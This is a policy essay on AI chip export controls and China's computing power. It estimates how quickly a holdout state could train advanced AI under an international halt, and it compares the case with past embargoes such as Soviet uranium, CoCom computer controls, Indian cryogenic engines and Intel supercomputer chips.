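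ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

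Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that month after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, whom US officials suspect of spying for China. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November. Soon afterwards, Blackwell chips turned up at a Shanghai data centre linked to the former Megaspeed executive. On 1 December Huang told two House committees in writing that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China "to the best of my knowledge", according to *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026). He also argued against tighter export controls in the statement.

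Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had assured people for years that the company's chips were not being diverted to China. In nearly 12 hours of questioning, he mostly answered "I do not recall" or "I don't know", according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused him of boosting Nvidia's profits by putting national security at risk. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said the committee wanted to find out who knew what and when, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

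Whatever the investigation concludes, the case shows a problem with rules that depend on what a supplier knows. Nvidia had shipped Megaspeed at least $7.5 billion of hardware, so it had a strong financial reason not to examine its customer too closely. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls rely on governments being able to check who uses a chip after it is sold and to detect diversion and remote access. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

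### Small states as conduits

A major power can get chips through Malaysia and Singapore or use chips inside their borders, though neither country is trying to build dangerous AI. Malaysia's trade figures suggest that smugglers moved more than $3 billion of chips to China. A small state can therefore undermine an agreement even if it is a member and is not a haven for developers.

Suppliers have much more influence over these countries than over China. A country that makes no AI chips of its own could lose its data-centre industry if suppliers stopped deliveries. The November rule threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and trade blacklists. Such threats can work quickly, as they seem to have done with India's exports to Russia.

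Cooperation with host governments may achieve more than threats, because these governments can inspect buildings and customs papers that a foreign supplier cannot. Singaporean police joined American agents for on-site checks of Megaspeed in 2025, and Singapore's government has investigated whether the company made false declarations about servers sent on to Malaysia. But host governments have investments to protect, and the pause on the Malaysian loan shows that the new rule has a cost for them too.

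Restrictions on five countries could also move the business to a sixth country. An agreement would need common rules for every member that hosts large data centres, including the rich Gulf states. Policing small states would then be part of restraining the major power, because it would look there for the chips it could not buy directly.

### Washington's reversals and Beijing's refusals

The United States has been inconsistent about selling chips to China. In 2025 alone, it banned H20 sales, allowed them again, and then agreed to let China buy the much stronger H200.

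Under the rule that put the H200 decision into effect (Federal Register, 2026), officials reviewed licence applications case by case instead of presuming they would refuse them. Exporters had to show that American customers would not go short, and could send China at most half as many of a given chip as they sold in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment, and the buyer had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely.

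Officials would still normally refuse chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in its own data centre in Malaysia.

Exporters asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,868 of them, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approved chips included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Defense Department lists as having alleged links to China's military. The number requested is close to the three million H200s in McGuire's hypothetical sale.

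Few of the approved chips seem to have arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the licence records covering December 2025 to May 2026 are marked "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia has since confirmed that it stopped shipping H200s to China despite having some licences.

Beijing is also limiting China's supply of chips. It restricted imports of H20s after Washington allowed their export again, and it has withheld permission for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. Those H200s would provide about two-thirds as much computing power as the chips Huawei makes in 2026. Beijing seems willing to give up some computing power now to build up Chinese suppliers.

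Beijing's refusal of H200s supports the critics' view that China wants independence whatever Washington does. But refusing them was easier while Chinese companies were renting better chips abroad. Beijing may become less selective now that the United States has restricted renting.

The reversals also served the United States poorly. Chinese companies could not count on American chips, so they had good reason to invest in domestic ones, yet they obtained enough foreign computing power in the meantime to keep training competitive models. Tan Kong Yam, an economist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, says the lesson for China is that it cannot depend on the goodwill of American executives. China could also conclude from the reversals that it cannot depend on American officials.

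### Would a treaty make suppliers steadier?

The president or his officials made all of these reversals, and could do so without asking Congress or any ally. A treaty would make such changes harder, because a government that wanted to resume sales would have to persuade the other members or publicly break its commitment. It would also have less reason to fear losing customers to a rival supplier, because the rival would be bound by the same rules.

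A treaty would also have a clearer purpose. American officials could defend H200 sales as a way to keep China dependent on Nvidia while the United States stayed ahead with better chips. Members of an agreement to limit AI could not easily make that argument, because any large sale to a holdout would help it develop the AI they had agreed to restrict.

A national law could provide some of the same stability. Congress has been more consistent than the administration, as the House vote on remote access suggests, and senators have proposed that Congress review licences for AI chips going to China. But a US law would not stop the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea from following their own policies.

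A treaty may also be less steady. Refusing Chinese customers costs Nvidia little while chips are scarce. But if members agreed to limit their own AI development, they would order fewer chips, and a large holdout might become the most eager buyer left. Refusing to sell would then cost chipmakers and their governments much more. Members might have to compensate them on a scale that the United States has never had to provide under its own policy.

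A treaty would also give the holdout more governments that it could threaten or reward separately, and a single important supplier that gave in would weaken the embargo for everyone. China's Commerce Ministry has already warned of countermeasures against the remote-access rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

Steady governments would not be enough to stop smuggling either. Ansari thinks some monitoring, such as checking cloud companies' billing records, is ready to use, and that identity checks on cloud customers could follow soon. Chips that securely measure their own use are much further away. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

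In the early years of an agreement, its members would therefore have to rely mostly on inspections, customs records and company reports. They could close the licensed and rental channels much more firmly than Washington has, but should expect some smuggling to continue. At the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2025, smuggled chips would give China more than half as much computing power each year as Huawei produced in 2026.

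## How much computing a holdout needs

China has a lot of computing power, but little compared with the United States. Which of these facts matters more depends on whether an agreement's members are still building more capable AI.

If the leaders are in a race with the holdout, the holdout's computing relative to theirs matters most. That ratio can shrink even while the holdout grows quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If their computing grew in line with spending and the holdout doubled its own every year, that ratio would fall by between a third and a half each year.

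If the members have instead halted development because they think the next generation of systems would be dangerous, the holdout needs only enough computing to train one dangerous system, not enough to match their data centres. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make a similar point in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They think the important question is how large the gap would be after American companies slowed down without a deal with China.

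### How long a training run takes

Nobody knows how much computing a dangerous system would take, so it helps to compare training runs of several sizes.

An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common choice for training. Developers get well under half of that in practice. *AsyncHZP* (2025), a paper on spreading training over many chips, measured 40 per cent on one model with its own method and 34 per cent with a more traditional one. At 40 per cent, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days:

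10^24 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds in a day) ≈ 29,000

A run of 10^24 FLOP would take five years on 16 H100s and less than an hour on 880,000. The 10^24 FLOP and 16-chip figures are limits in the MIRI team's draft treaty, and 880,000 is Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production in H100-equivalents. The table adds two larger runs and two real Chinese clusters.

| Computing | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
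|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 5 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
| 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | 6 days | 19 months | 16 years |
| 50,000 Chinese AI chips | 1 day | 3 months | 2.6 years |
| 880,000 H100-equivalents | 47 minutes | 3 days | 33 days |

These times are about 70% longer than the earlier example of 10^26 FLOP on H100s implies, because that example assumed faster 8-bit arithmetic.

Chi and Xu (2026) describe both clusters in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, an article in the state-run Global Times. China Telecom used the smaller cluster, and the delivery company Meituan used the larger. The table counts each chip in both clusters as 0.6 of an H100, the ratio DeepSeek's researchers measured for the 910C. The estimate for Meituan is rougher because Chi and Xu do not name its chips.

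The bottom row is too favourable to the holdout. Huawei sells its chips to many companies, which use a lot of them to serve customers. Suppose a government took a quarter of them for one project and got three-quarters of their rated speed, as DeepSeek's tests of the 910C suggest. The project would have the equivalent of 165,000 H100s. If it could connect all the chips well enough, it could complete 10^26 FLOP in two and a half weeks and 10^27 in six months.

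Developers also need computing for experiments and for training after the main run. MiniMax (2026), a Chinese developer, says that reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluation take 30 to 40 per cent of its research computing. If a whole project needed three times the computing of its main run, a model of 10^27 FLOP would take about a year and a half.

Even after these corrections, one year of Huawei's chip production is enough for a training run of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP. A run of 10^28 FLOP would take the same chips nearly five years, which is too long to be practical. Denying chips could therefore prevent a major power from training a dangerous system today only if such a system needs roughly 10^28 FLOP or more.

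### Better algorithms lower the requirement

The computing needed for a given capability falls as developers find better methods. Epoch AI studied 231 language models and found that the computing needed halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold drop each year. The plausible range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months.

More recent estimates are similar or higher. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running open models falls threefold a year, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a figure of 3.2 from the same line of research, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.5 to 6.8. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' capabilities with the computing used to train them. It estimates that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a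 year, or ninefold among the most efficient models, with a range from 3 to 40.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists several of these figures beside Amodei's guess of about fourfold. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because some describe the cost of training a model and others the cost of running one. Running costs fall partly because small models learn from large ones, but someone has to train the large model first.

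The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post on the MIRI team's website. It measures how quickly developers reduced the training computing needed to match an existing capability. For each level of capability, the post draws a line through the models that set successive records for using the least computing. The median line gives a 16-fold improvement a year, and a weighted average gives 60-fold. The post's forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with a range of 2- to 200-fold.

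This catch-up rate would probably be lower during a halt. A developer following others knows what is possible, and it can use the leaders' published methods and train on their models' answers. A holdout trying to go further than anyone else would have less help.

Efficiency gains may also be smaller for small projects. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured progress came from two changes that help more as training runs get larger. At 2023 computing levels, the move from older networks to the "transformer" behind today's language models accounts for 72 per cent of the gains on a logarithmic scale. A better balance between model size and training data accounts for most of the rest. In very small runs of 10^16 FLOP, the total improvement over a decade could be only 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year. But one H100 can complete a run that small in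 25 seconds, so even a poor haven could do larger runs and would probably see larger gains.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of improving efficiency. The "access effect" lets more developers afford a given level of performance, while the "performance effect" gives every developer better performance for the same investment. In their example, the developer with the most computing reaches a capability first. A developer with a moderate budget reaches it later, after efficiency improves further, but by then the leader can do much more.

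In a race, the performance effect therefore helps the leader stay ahead. Under a halt, the members lose that benefit but the access effect continues, so the holdout steadily approaches the capability they stopped short of. The holdout might also reach it first, and the members would then have no experience of their own with the danger.

### Crossing time

*Crossing time* is how long a denied state needs before its computing suffices for a given capability. It depends on four quantities:

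- R is the computing required today, such as the number of H100s that could complete the training run in three months.
- H is the computing that the holdout can use for the run, in the same units.
- e is the yearly efficiency gain, so e = 3 means that the requirement falls to a third each year. It is not the mathematical constant of the same name.
- g is the yearly growth in the holdout's computing, so g = 2 means that it doubles.

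After t years the requirement is R ÷ e^t and the holdout has H × g^t. The two are equal when (e × g)^t = R ÷ H, which gives:

t = ln(R/H) ÷ ln(e × g)

Suppose a major power has a hundredth of the computing it needs and doubles its supply every year. With e = 3, the crossing time is 4.61 ÷ 1.79, or about 2.6 years. With e = 1.5, it is about 4.2 years.

A haven is in a much weaker position. It might have ten H100s when the run needs a million, which is a 100,000-fold gap. If it also can't buy more, g = 1, and with e = 3 it needs about 10.5 years to close the gap.

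| Yearly efficiency gain (e) | Major power: 100-fold gap, computing doubles | Haven: 100,000-fold gap, no growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.2 years | 28 years |
| 3 | 2.6 years | 10.5 years |
| 6 | 1.9 years | 6.4 years |
| 20 | 1.2 years | 3.8 years |

The haven's crossing time is far more sensitive to e, because the haven can advance only through better algorithms. Members of an agreement could feel safe about havens for decades on the lowest estimate of e, but for less than four years on the highest.

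The formula also shows how each kind of denial would affect a major power. Refusing chips reduces H, but with e = 3, halving the holdout's computing by stopping smuggling would add only about five months to the crossing time. Refusing chipmaking tools and memory reduces g, and if the holdout's computing stopped growing altogether, the crossing time would rise from 2.6 to 4.2 years. Controls on tools act slowly, but if the members applied them early, they could delay the crossing more than a perfect ban on finished chips.

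China's computing power for AI could plausibly double every year, though this rate is uncertain. Chi and Xu report that it grew by 146 per cent in the year to September 2026, a factor of about 2.5. Epoch AI's figures suggest slower growth. China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Huawei's production in 2026 would add less than half that amount, before counting other Chinese makers and smuggled chips.

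A holdout could shorten the crossing time by pooling its chips. Meituan's cluster can perform roughly 10^26 FLOP in three months. If a dangerous system needs a hundred times that, or about 10^28 FLOP, a government that combined the equivalent of 165,000 H100s would narrow the gap to about 18-fold and cut the crossing time from 2.6 years to 1.6. Governments can reorganise data centres faster than they can build chip factories, and foreign observers might not notice until the work was well under way.

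The formula treats e and g as constant and assumes that computing is the only thing the holdout lacks. Real progress would be uneven. Gains have depended heavily on a few large advances, and a halt would remove many of the researchers who make them. But AI systems could speed up the remaining research.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds that the best Chinese models are only about three months behind the best American ones. The gap ought to be much wider if computing were decisive. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1, an American model available to the public, had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the leaders.

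A similar formula roughly estimates the lag due to computing alone. A follower trails by ln(A/H) ÷ ln(e × a) years, where A is the leader's computing, H is the follower's, and a is the yearly growth in the leader's computing. The United States has about seven times as much computing as China by Epoch AI's count, or five times after adding what Chinese companies rent abroad. If the leader's computing grows 3.3-fold a year, like the world total, and e is 3, China should trail by about eight months with the fivefold gap.

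Chinese developers have come closer than that, but how much closer depends on the test. Epoch AI puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results probably better reflect what the models can do.

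*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 on its general index, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. The firm then added harder software and science tasks and more unpublished questions. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reports that Kimi scores 47 on the new version, against 65 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. Kimi fell from fourth place to twelfth. Newer American models account for some of the change, but the new tests also seem to have exposed weaknesses that the old ones missed.

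Raschka's index uses a common scale over time, so this revision does not affect his comparison. But he counts only models the public can use, and American companies may have reached Kimi's level earlier with models they did not release. A government that seized control of a company's research would get those models too.

The gap has narrowed unevenly. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, measures it with Epoch AI's capabilities index. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then rose to about 9 by November 2025. In 2026, it was 5 points between Claude Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

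Chinese developers also spend far less. Stanford University figures cited in *MiniMax创始人罕见访谈* (汤, 2026) put private investment in AI in 2025 at $286 billion in the United States and $12 billion in China. The same figures show the two countries' best models 2.7 per cent apart on one popular ranking in March 2026. The review *Kimi K3* attributes that model to good execution in data, algorithms and scaling, with "far, far fewer resources" than its American rivals had. Supporters of chip denial can't dismiss this engineering as imitation, and it would still be useful to China during a halt.

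### Training on Chinese chips

Several Chinese companies can now train large models without Nvidia chips. *MindVL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a Huawei model for text and images that was trained on the company's Ascend chips. The model's largest version has 671 billion parameters, the same number as DeepSeek's V3, so it may have started from a language model that DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia chips.

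The examples from 2026 are stronger. Chi and Xu say China Telecom used its 8,192 Ascend chips for every stage of training Xing4.1-Preview, a model with 285 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active at a time. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, or small piece of text. By that rule, training such a model passes 10^24 FLOP after about 10 trillion tokens, a normal amount for a large model. Meituan did all the training of LongCat-2.0 on 50,000 Chinese chips, and ByteDance used Chinese chips for the main training run of its Seed-OSS models.

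DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Ascend chips is therefore no longer a good guide to what Chinese hardware can do. The software still slows developers down. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) finds that Huawei's version of a popular program for running models has only some of the features available on Nvidia chips, and that the set of features changes between releases. China Telecom's engineers had to change their model's design to suit the chips, which raised training speed by 15 to 30 per cent.

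MiniMax went further with its M4 model, which keeps most of its working memory on ordinary solid-state drives, partly because high-bandwidth memory is scarce in China. MiniMax says that, at the same speed per user, M4 on Huawei's 950DT handles three times as much work as a rival model on Nvidia's GB300, although the 950DT has 13 per cent of the computing power and half the memory. The comparison involves two different models, so the advantage comes from M4's design, not the chip. It still shows that a company can make up for much of the performance lost to weak hardware, at least when running a model.

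But the company's founder, Yan Junjie, gave M4 only 50 points out of 100 and said that limited computing was the biggest constraint in building it. In an earlier interview quoted by 汤, Yan said constraints had made the company's staff better engineers and researchers. Both can be true, because scarcity encourages efficiency, but an efficient developer could still do more with extra chips.

None of this shows that China could have trained its best models on Chinese chips alone. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and that those chips played a vital part in training Kimi K3. The three-month gap therefore applies to Chinese developers who still had American hardware.

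### Foreign chips and distillation

*Distillation* means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The new model can reach similar performance with less computing because it learns from the results of the other model's training. Developers often distill their own models, but American companies forbid rivals to distill theirs.

SCSP reports that, according to Anthropic, four Chinese companies used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts for at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes how Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output. Anthropic's counts are a competitor's allegations, but the Chinese documents make it hard to doubt that the practice is common.

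It is harder to say how much distillation helped. Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba, 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. If the number of exchanges determined the result, Alibaba should lead and Moonshot should be far behind. But the counts cover different periods and include only the activity Anthropic detected, so a large effect is still possible. SCSP itself says the narrowing gap does not prove that distillation caused it.

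Foreign chips are easier to assess. They made up nearly half of the computing inside China at the end of 2025, and rented chips abroad supplied roughly 30 per cent of all the computing available to Chinese companies. Without either, the companies would have had a little over a third of the computing they used. Under the same assumptions, that loss would lengthen the expected lag from eight months to about 13. The effect on companies such as Moonshot would be larger, because they relied on foreign chips for their most demanding work.

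Chinese models were only three or four months behind on public tests, although computing alone suggests eight. Distillation could explain most of the difference, but so could good engineering or tests that overstate Chinese models' abilities. DeepSeek's researchers gave the most direct estimate in internal discussions in October 2026, which Parekh also relays. They thought the gap could grow from three to six months now to nine months if American companies stopped distillation completely. That would make distillation worth three to six months, about as much as foreign chips.

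Both sources of help are now shrinking. American companies have strengthened their safeguards since September, and the remote-access rule followed in November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the developer Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of the safeguards, and that the remote-access rule could delay the launch until 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

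Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also forecasts a gap of up to nine months, and Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, cites a CNBC report that the gap could widen through 2027. Tao quotes Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert, who thinks the gap "could persist for quite some time". If the gap stayed at about three months through 2027 despite the new restrictions, that would be strong evidence that computing matters less than supporters of denial believe.

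A gap of nine months or even 13 would be valuable in a race, but it would protect the members of a halt only briefly. Once they stopped, the holdout could use distillation to approach the level of any model they still offered to the public. Going further would be harder, because the holdout would have no stronger model to learn from and would have to rely more on its own computing and research. For that stage, an efficiency gain of 1.5 or 3 is therefore a better assumption than the catch-up rate of 20. The members would have the most influence before the halt, when they choose how capable their last public models are, because a major power could probably match those models within about a year.

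## What past embargoes on large states achieved

The crossing times in the last section depend on assumed growth rates. Past embargoes offer a rougher check, because governments have tried several times to hold back a large state by refusing to supply it. The four cases closest to chip denial involved uranium ore for the Soviet Union, computers for the Soviet bloc, rocket engines for India, and Intel processors for Chinese supercomputers.

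### Uranium and the first Soviet bomb

In the 1940s the United States and Britain tried to corner the world's uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, led the effort through the Combined Development Trust (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2014). The trust seemed close to success in December 1945, when Groves (1945) reported in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* that its members controlled 97 per cent of the output of the countries then producing uranium. The British Empire controlled 60 per cent of the large low-grade deposits that miners could soon develop, and Sweden had the rest.

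Groves predicted that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb, and President Truman thought it would never build one, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. American intelligence agencies expected one sooner, most probably in 1953. One of their estimates, from October 1946, gave a range of 1950 to 1953, according to a CIA history. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

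The 97 per cent figure covered only countries that were already producing uranium, so it was a poor guide to how much the Soviet Union could mine once it had to. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), which summarises a history by Michael Gordin, says the Soviet Union had 40 per cent of the world's known reserves. Commentators at the time did not realise this, or that Soviet engineers could make good use of German uranium.

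Groves had relied even more on the weakness of Soviet industry. According to War on the Rocks, he wrote in 1948 that the Soviet Union could not build a bomb within a decade even with the complete American blueprints. He knew how large the job had been, since one uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had needed 12,000 construction drawings. But the Americans had pursued several routes to bomb material at once because they did not know which would work. The Soviet Union could concentrate on one that had worked, and its spies had supplied much of the design.

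The embargo on uranium ore may have delayed the first Soviet nuclear test, though nobody can say by how much. But Soviet planners needed only enough uranium for a first bomb, which was a tiny part of the world's output. A holdout with 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power could be in a similar position if it needs only one large training run.

### Computers for the Soviet bloc

From the late 1940s, the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on exports to communist countries through an informal body, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter from a 1979 study for the US Congress, describes CoCom's history and counts the exceptions CoCom approved, including some for computers.

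CoCom's members restricted exports of the newest technologies to the Soviet Union and lifted each restriction after about five years on average, according to *Terms for Soviet access to Western computer technology* (1988), an essay that argued for more trade. They aimed to keep the Soviet Union behind, and it did stay behind. Western experts quoted in Time estimated the lag at three to ten years, depending on the technology, and saw no sign that it was closing. Asia Times reports that by the mid-1980s the Soviet Union was at least seven years behind in electronics, despite heavy spending on Zelenograd, a closed city devoted to the industry.

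A steady seven-year lag is large in a field that moves quickly. The number of transistors on a leading chip doubled roughly every two years, so Soviet chips would have had about one-eleventh as many as Western ones. But if Western engineers had stopped improving their chips, Soviet engineers could have caught up in about seven years.

Smuggling and espionage did not close the gap. In the early 1980s a Soviet intelligence officer gave France documents, now known as the Farewell papers, about the Soviet programme for acquiring Western technology. *Balancing the National Interest*, a study of export controls by the US National Academies, draws on them. Between 1976 and 1980 the programme met more than 3,500 specific requests from 12 industrial ministries for equipment and documents. Soviet officials estimated that Western export controls covered about 70 per cent of what they obtained. The share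 was much the same from 1981 to 1985, when the controls were stricter. The embargo failed to stop a great deal of technology from getting through, but the Soviet industry stayed years behind because the West kept replacing the machines that Soviet engineers were copying.

It is harder to say how much of the lag the embargo caused. The CIA assessment *Soviet Computer Technology: Little Prospect for Catching Up* attributes much of it to the Soviet system. Ministries quarrelled, and computer makers largely ignored their customers and were slow to repair machines. Weaknesses in microelectronics and test equipment also held back Soviet computers. Cappiello (2010), in a thesis on the 1960s, concludes that policies on both sides widened the gap far more than anyone had expected.

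China got much easier access to Western computers and chip technology than the Soviet Union did, and it built a large electronics industry. Asia Times treats this contrast as evidence that CoCom worked. But China was also opening its economy to foreign companies and private business, so we can't tell from this contrast how much the embargo held the Soviet Union back and how much central planning did. Today's Chinese chipmakers, like the Soviet ones, are trying to catch up with technology that keeps improving, but they have demanding customers and compete with one another.

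### Rocket engines for India

A cryogenic rocket engine burns gases that have been cooled into liquids, usually hydrogen and oxygen. India wanted one to lift heavy communications satellites into high orbits. In the early 1980s a study team at its space agency, ISRO, wrote a 15-volume report that recommended an engine with 10 tonnes of thrust. According to Frontline, the first funding came only in 1986, for a laboratory and a one-tonne test engine.

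ISRO then sought a quicker way and arranged to buy both engines and the technology to make them from the Soviet organisation Glavkosmos. In May 1992 the United States imposed two-year sanctions on ISRO and Glavkosmos. Neither could receive licensed American exports, sell to the United States or win American government contracts, according to an announcement archived by the Federation of American Scientists. The United States cited the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier countries to limit the spread of missiles. Indian writers have long found this reason weak. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) points out that no country has fielded a missile with a cryogenic engine, and Thakur (2014) repeats reports that the United States also had commercial motives.

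Russia, which had inherited the contract, suspended it in 1993. Under a new deal it sold India seven engines but not the technology, FlightGlobal reports.

Indian officials were "not unduly worried" and thought they could develop the engine themselves, according to Down To Earth's *Indian officials optimistic* (1993). But six weeks later, India Environment Portal's *Countdown to self reliance* (1993) called the cancellation a setback to India's hopes of entering the satellite-launch market by 2000.

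India's government told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that ISRO began work on its own full-size engine in 1994 and first flew it in April 2010, when the launch failed. The engine first flew successfully on 5 January 2014, making India the sixth country to master the technology, according to a government answer to the Lok Sabha (2014).

The Space Review's *GSLV-D5 success* argues that India should have reached this point two decades earlier and names the denial of technology as one of the major reasons for the delay. Twenty years probably overstates the effect of that denial, because ISRO would have needed time to master the engine even with Russian teachers. ISRO also lost the head of one of its liquid-fuel rocket projects, Nambi Narayanan, to a false spying charge, which Deccan Chronicle's *How scandal, curbs hit cryogenic engine project* calls a major setback. Money was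 short too. India's entire space budget for 1995–96 was $330 million, a small fraction of what China now spends on chips. ISRO also had seven Russian engines, so it could launch satellites while its own engine was late.

The Indian case is useful for thinking about chips because engineers who could examine and fly those finished engines still took 20 years to make one that worked. Selling a holdout finished chips while refusing it the tools to make them could similarly delay its own chip production. But the holdout could use the chips in the meantime, which an agreement to limit AI would be meant to prevent.

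### Intel processors for Chinese supercomputers

In 2014 the world's fastest supercomputer was Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine with Intel processors. Its operators planned to use more Intel processors to double its peak speed in 2015 to 110 petaflops, or 110 quadrillion operations a second (TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China*). eWeek's *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers* reports that in February 2015 the US Commerce Department blocked sales to four Chinese supercomputing centres because it feared that China was using their machines for nuclear weapons work. Intel told The Register (2015) that the department had refused it an export licence for several Chinese supercomputer projects.

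In June 2016, 16 months after the ban, China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which ran on Chinese-designed processors and was nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2 on the standard test. Processors take years to design, so the work had almost certainly begun before the ban, though people who doubt that export controls work often cite this machine. The ban did delay its target, Tianhe-2, which got its upgrade only in 2018, with Chinese accelerators in place of Intel's.

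The ban also covered only one type of part and four buyers, leaving Chinese designers free to use foreign software, factories and memory. Washington did not blacklist two of those designers, Phytium and Sunway Microelectronics, until 2021. TSMC was making Phytium's processors at the time, according to a Washington Post report cited in TechSpot's *US adds seven more Chinese supercomputing entities to blacklist*. By then TaihuLight had fallen to fourth place, behind one Japanese and two American machines.

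TaihuLight shows that a large state can equip one prestigious project with chips it designed itself when nobody has restricted its access to manufacturing. TaihuLight needed about 41,000 processors. Huawei makes more than 30 times as many AI chips in a year, but still produces less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. TaihuLight is therefore a weak precedent for a country that wants to match American AI companies, but a stronger one for a government that wants enough chips for one project.

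### Foreign help and the spread of nuclear weapons

Four cases are too few to separate the effect of denial from everything else, so it helps to look at research on nuclear weapons, which covers many more countries. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) studied 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 to see whether those that received "sensitive nuclear assistance" were more likely to get the bomb. He counted help with designing or building a weapon, help with plants that make bomb material, and significant supplies of the material itself, but not ordinary research reactors or power stations.

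Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in that period, and three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance. In Kroenig's model, such assistance raised a country's chance of acquiring the bomb in a given year by 711 per cent, to about eight times what it would otherwise have been. Among only the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, the increase was 338 per cent. To make a fairer comparison, he also matched recipients with similar countries that had received no help, and the increase was more than 1,200 per cent.

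Industrial capacity mattered even more. A country that made its own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity was about 31 times as likely to acquire nuclear weapons as a similar country that did not meet that standard. A major power easily meets any such standard, and it keeps its factories and engineers even if suppliers withhold their help.

The exact percentages are not very reliable, because the full model has nine explanatory variables and only nine acquisitions to explain, so a few countries could change the results a great deal. Kroenig's findings did hold when he left out China, Israel and Pakistan in turn. Matching also cannot correct for how badly each government wanted the bomb, and France and China may have helped countries that were already determined to build one. Help was not enough on its own. Of the 12 recipients Kroenig lists, eight had not acquired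 the bomb by the time he wrote, including Japan, Brazil and Libya.

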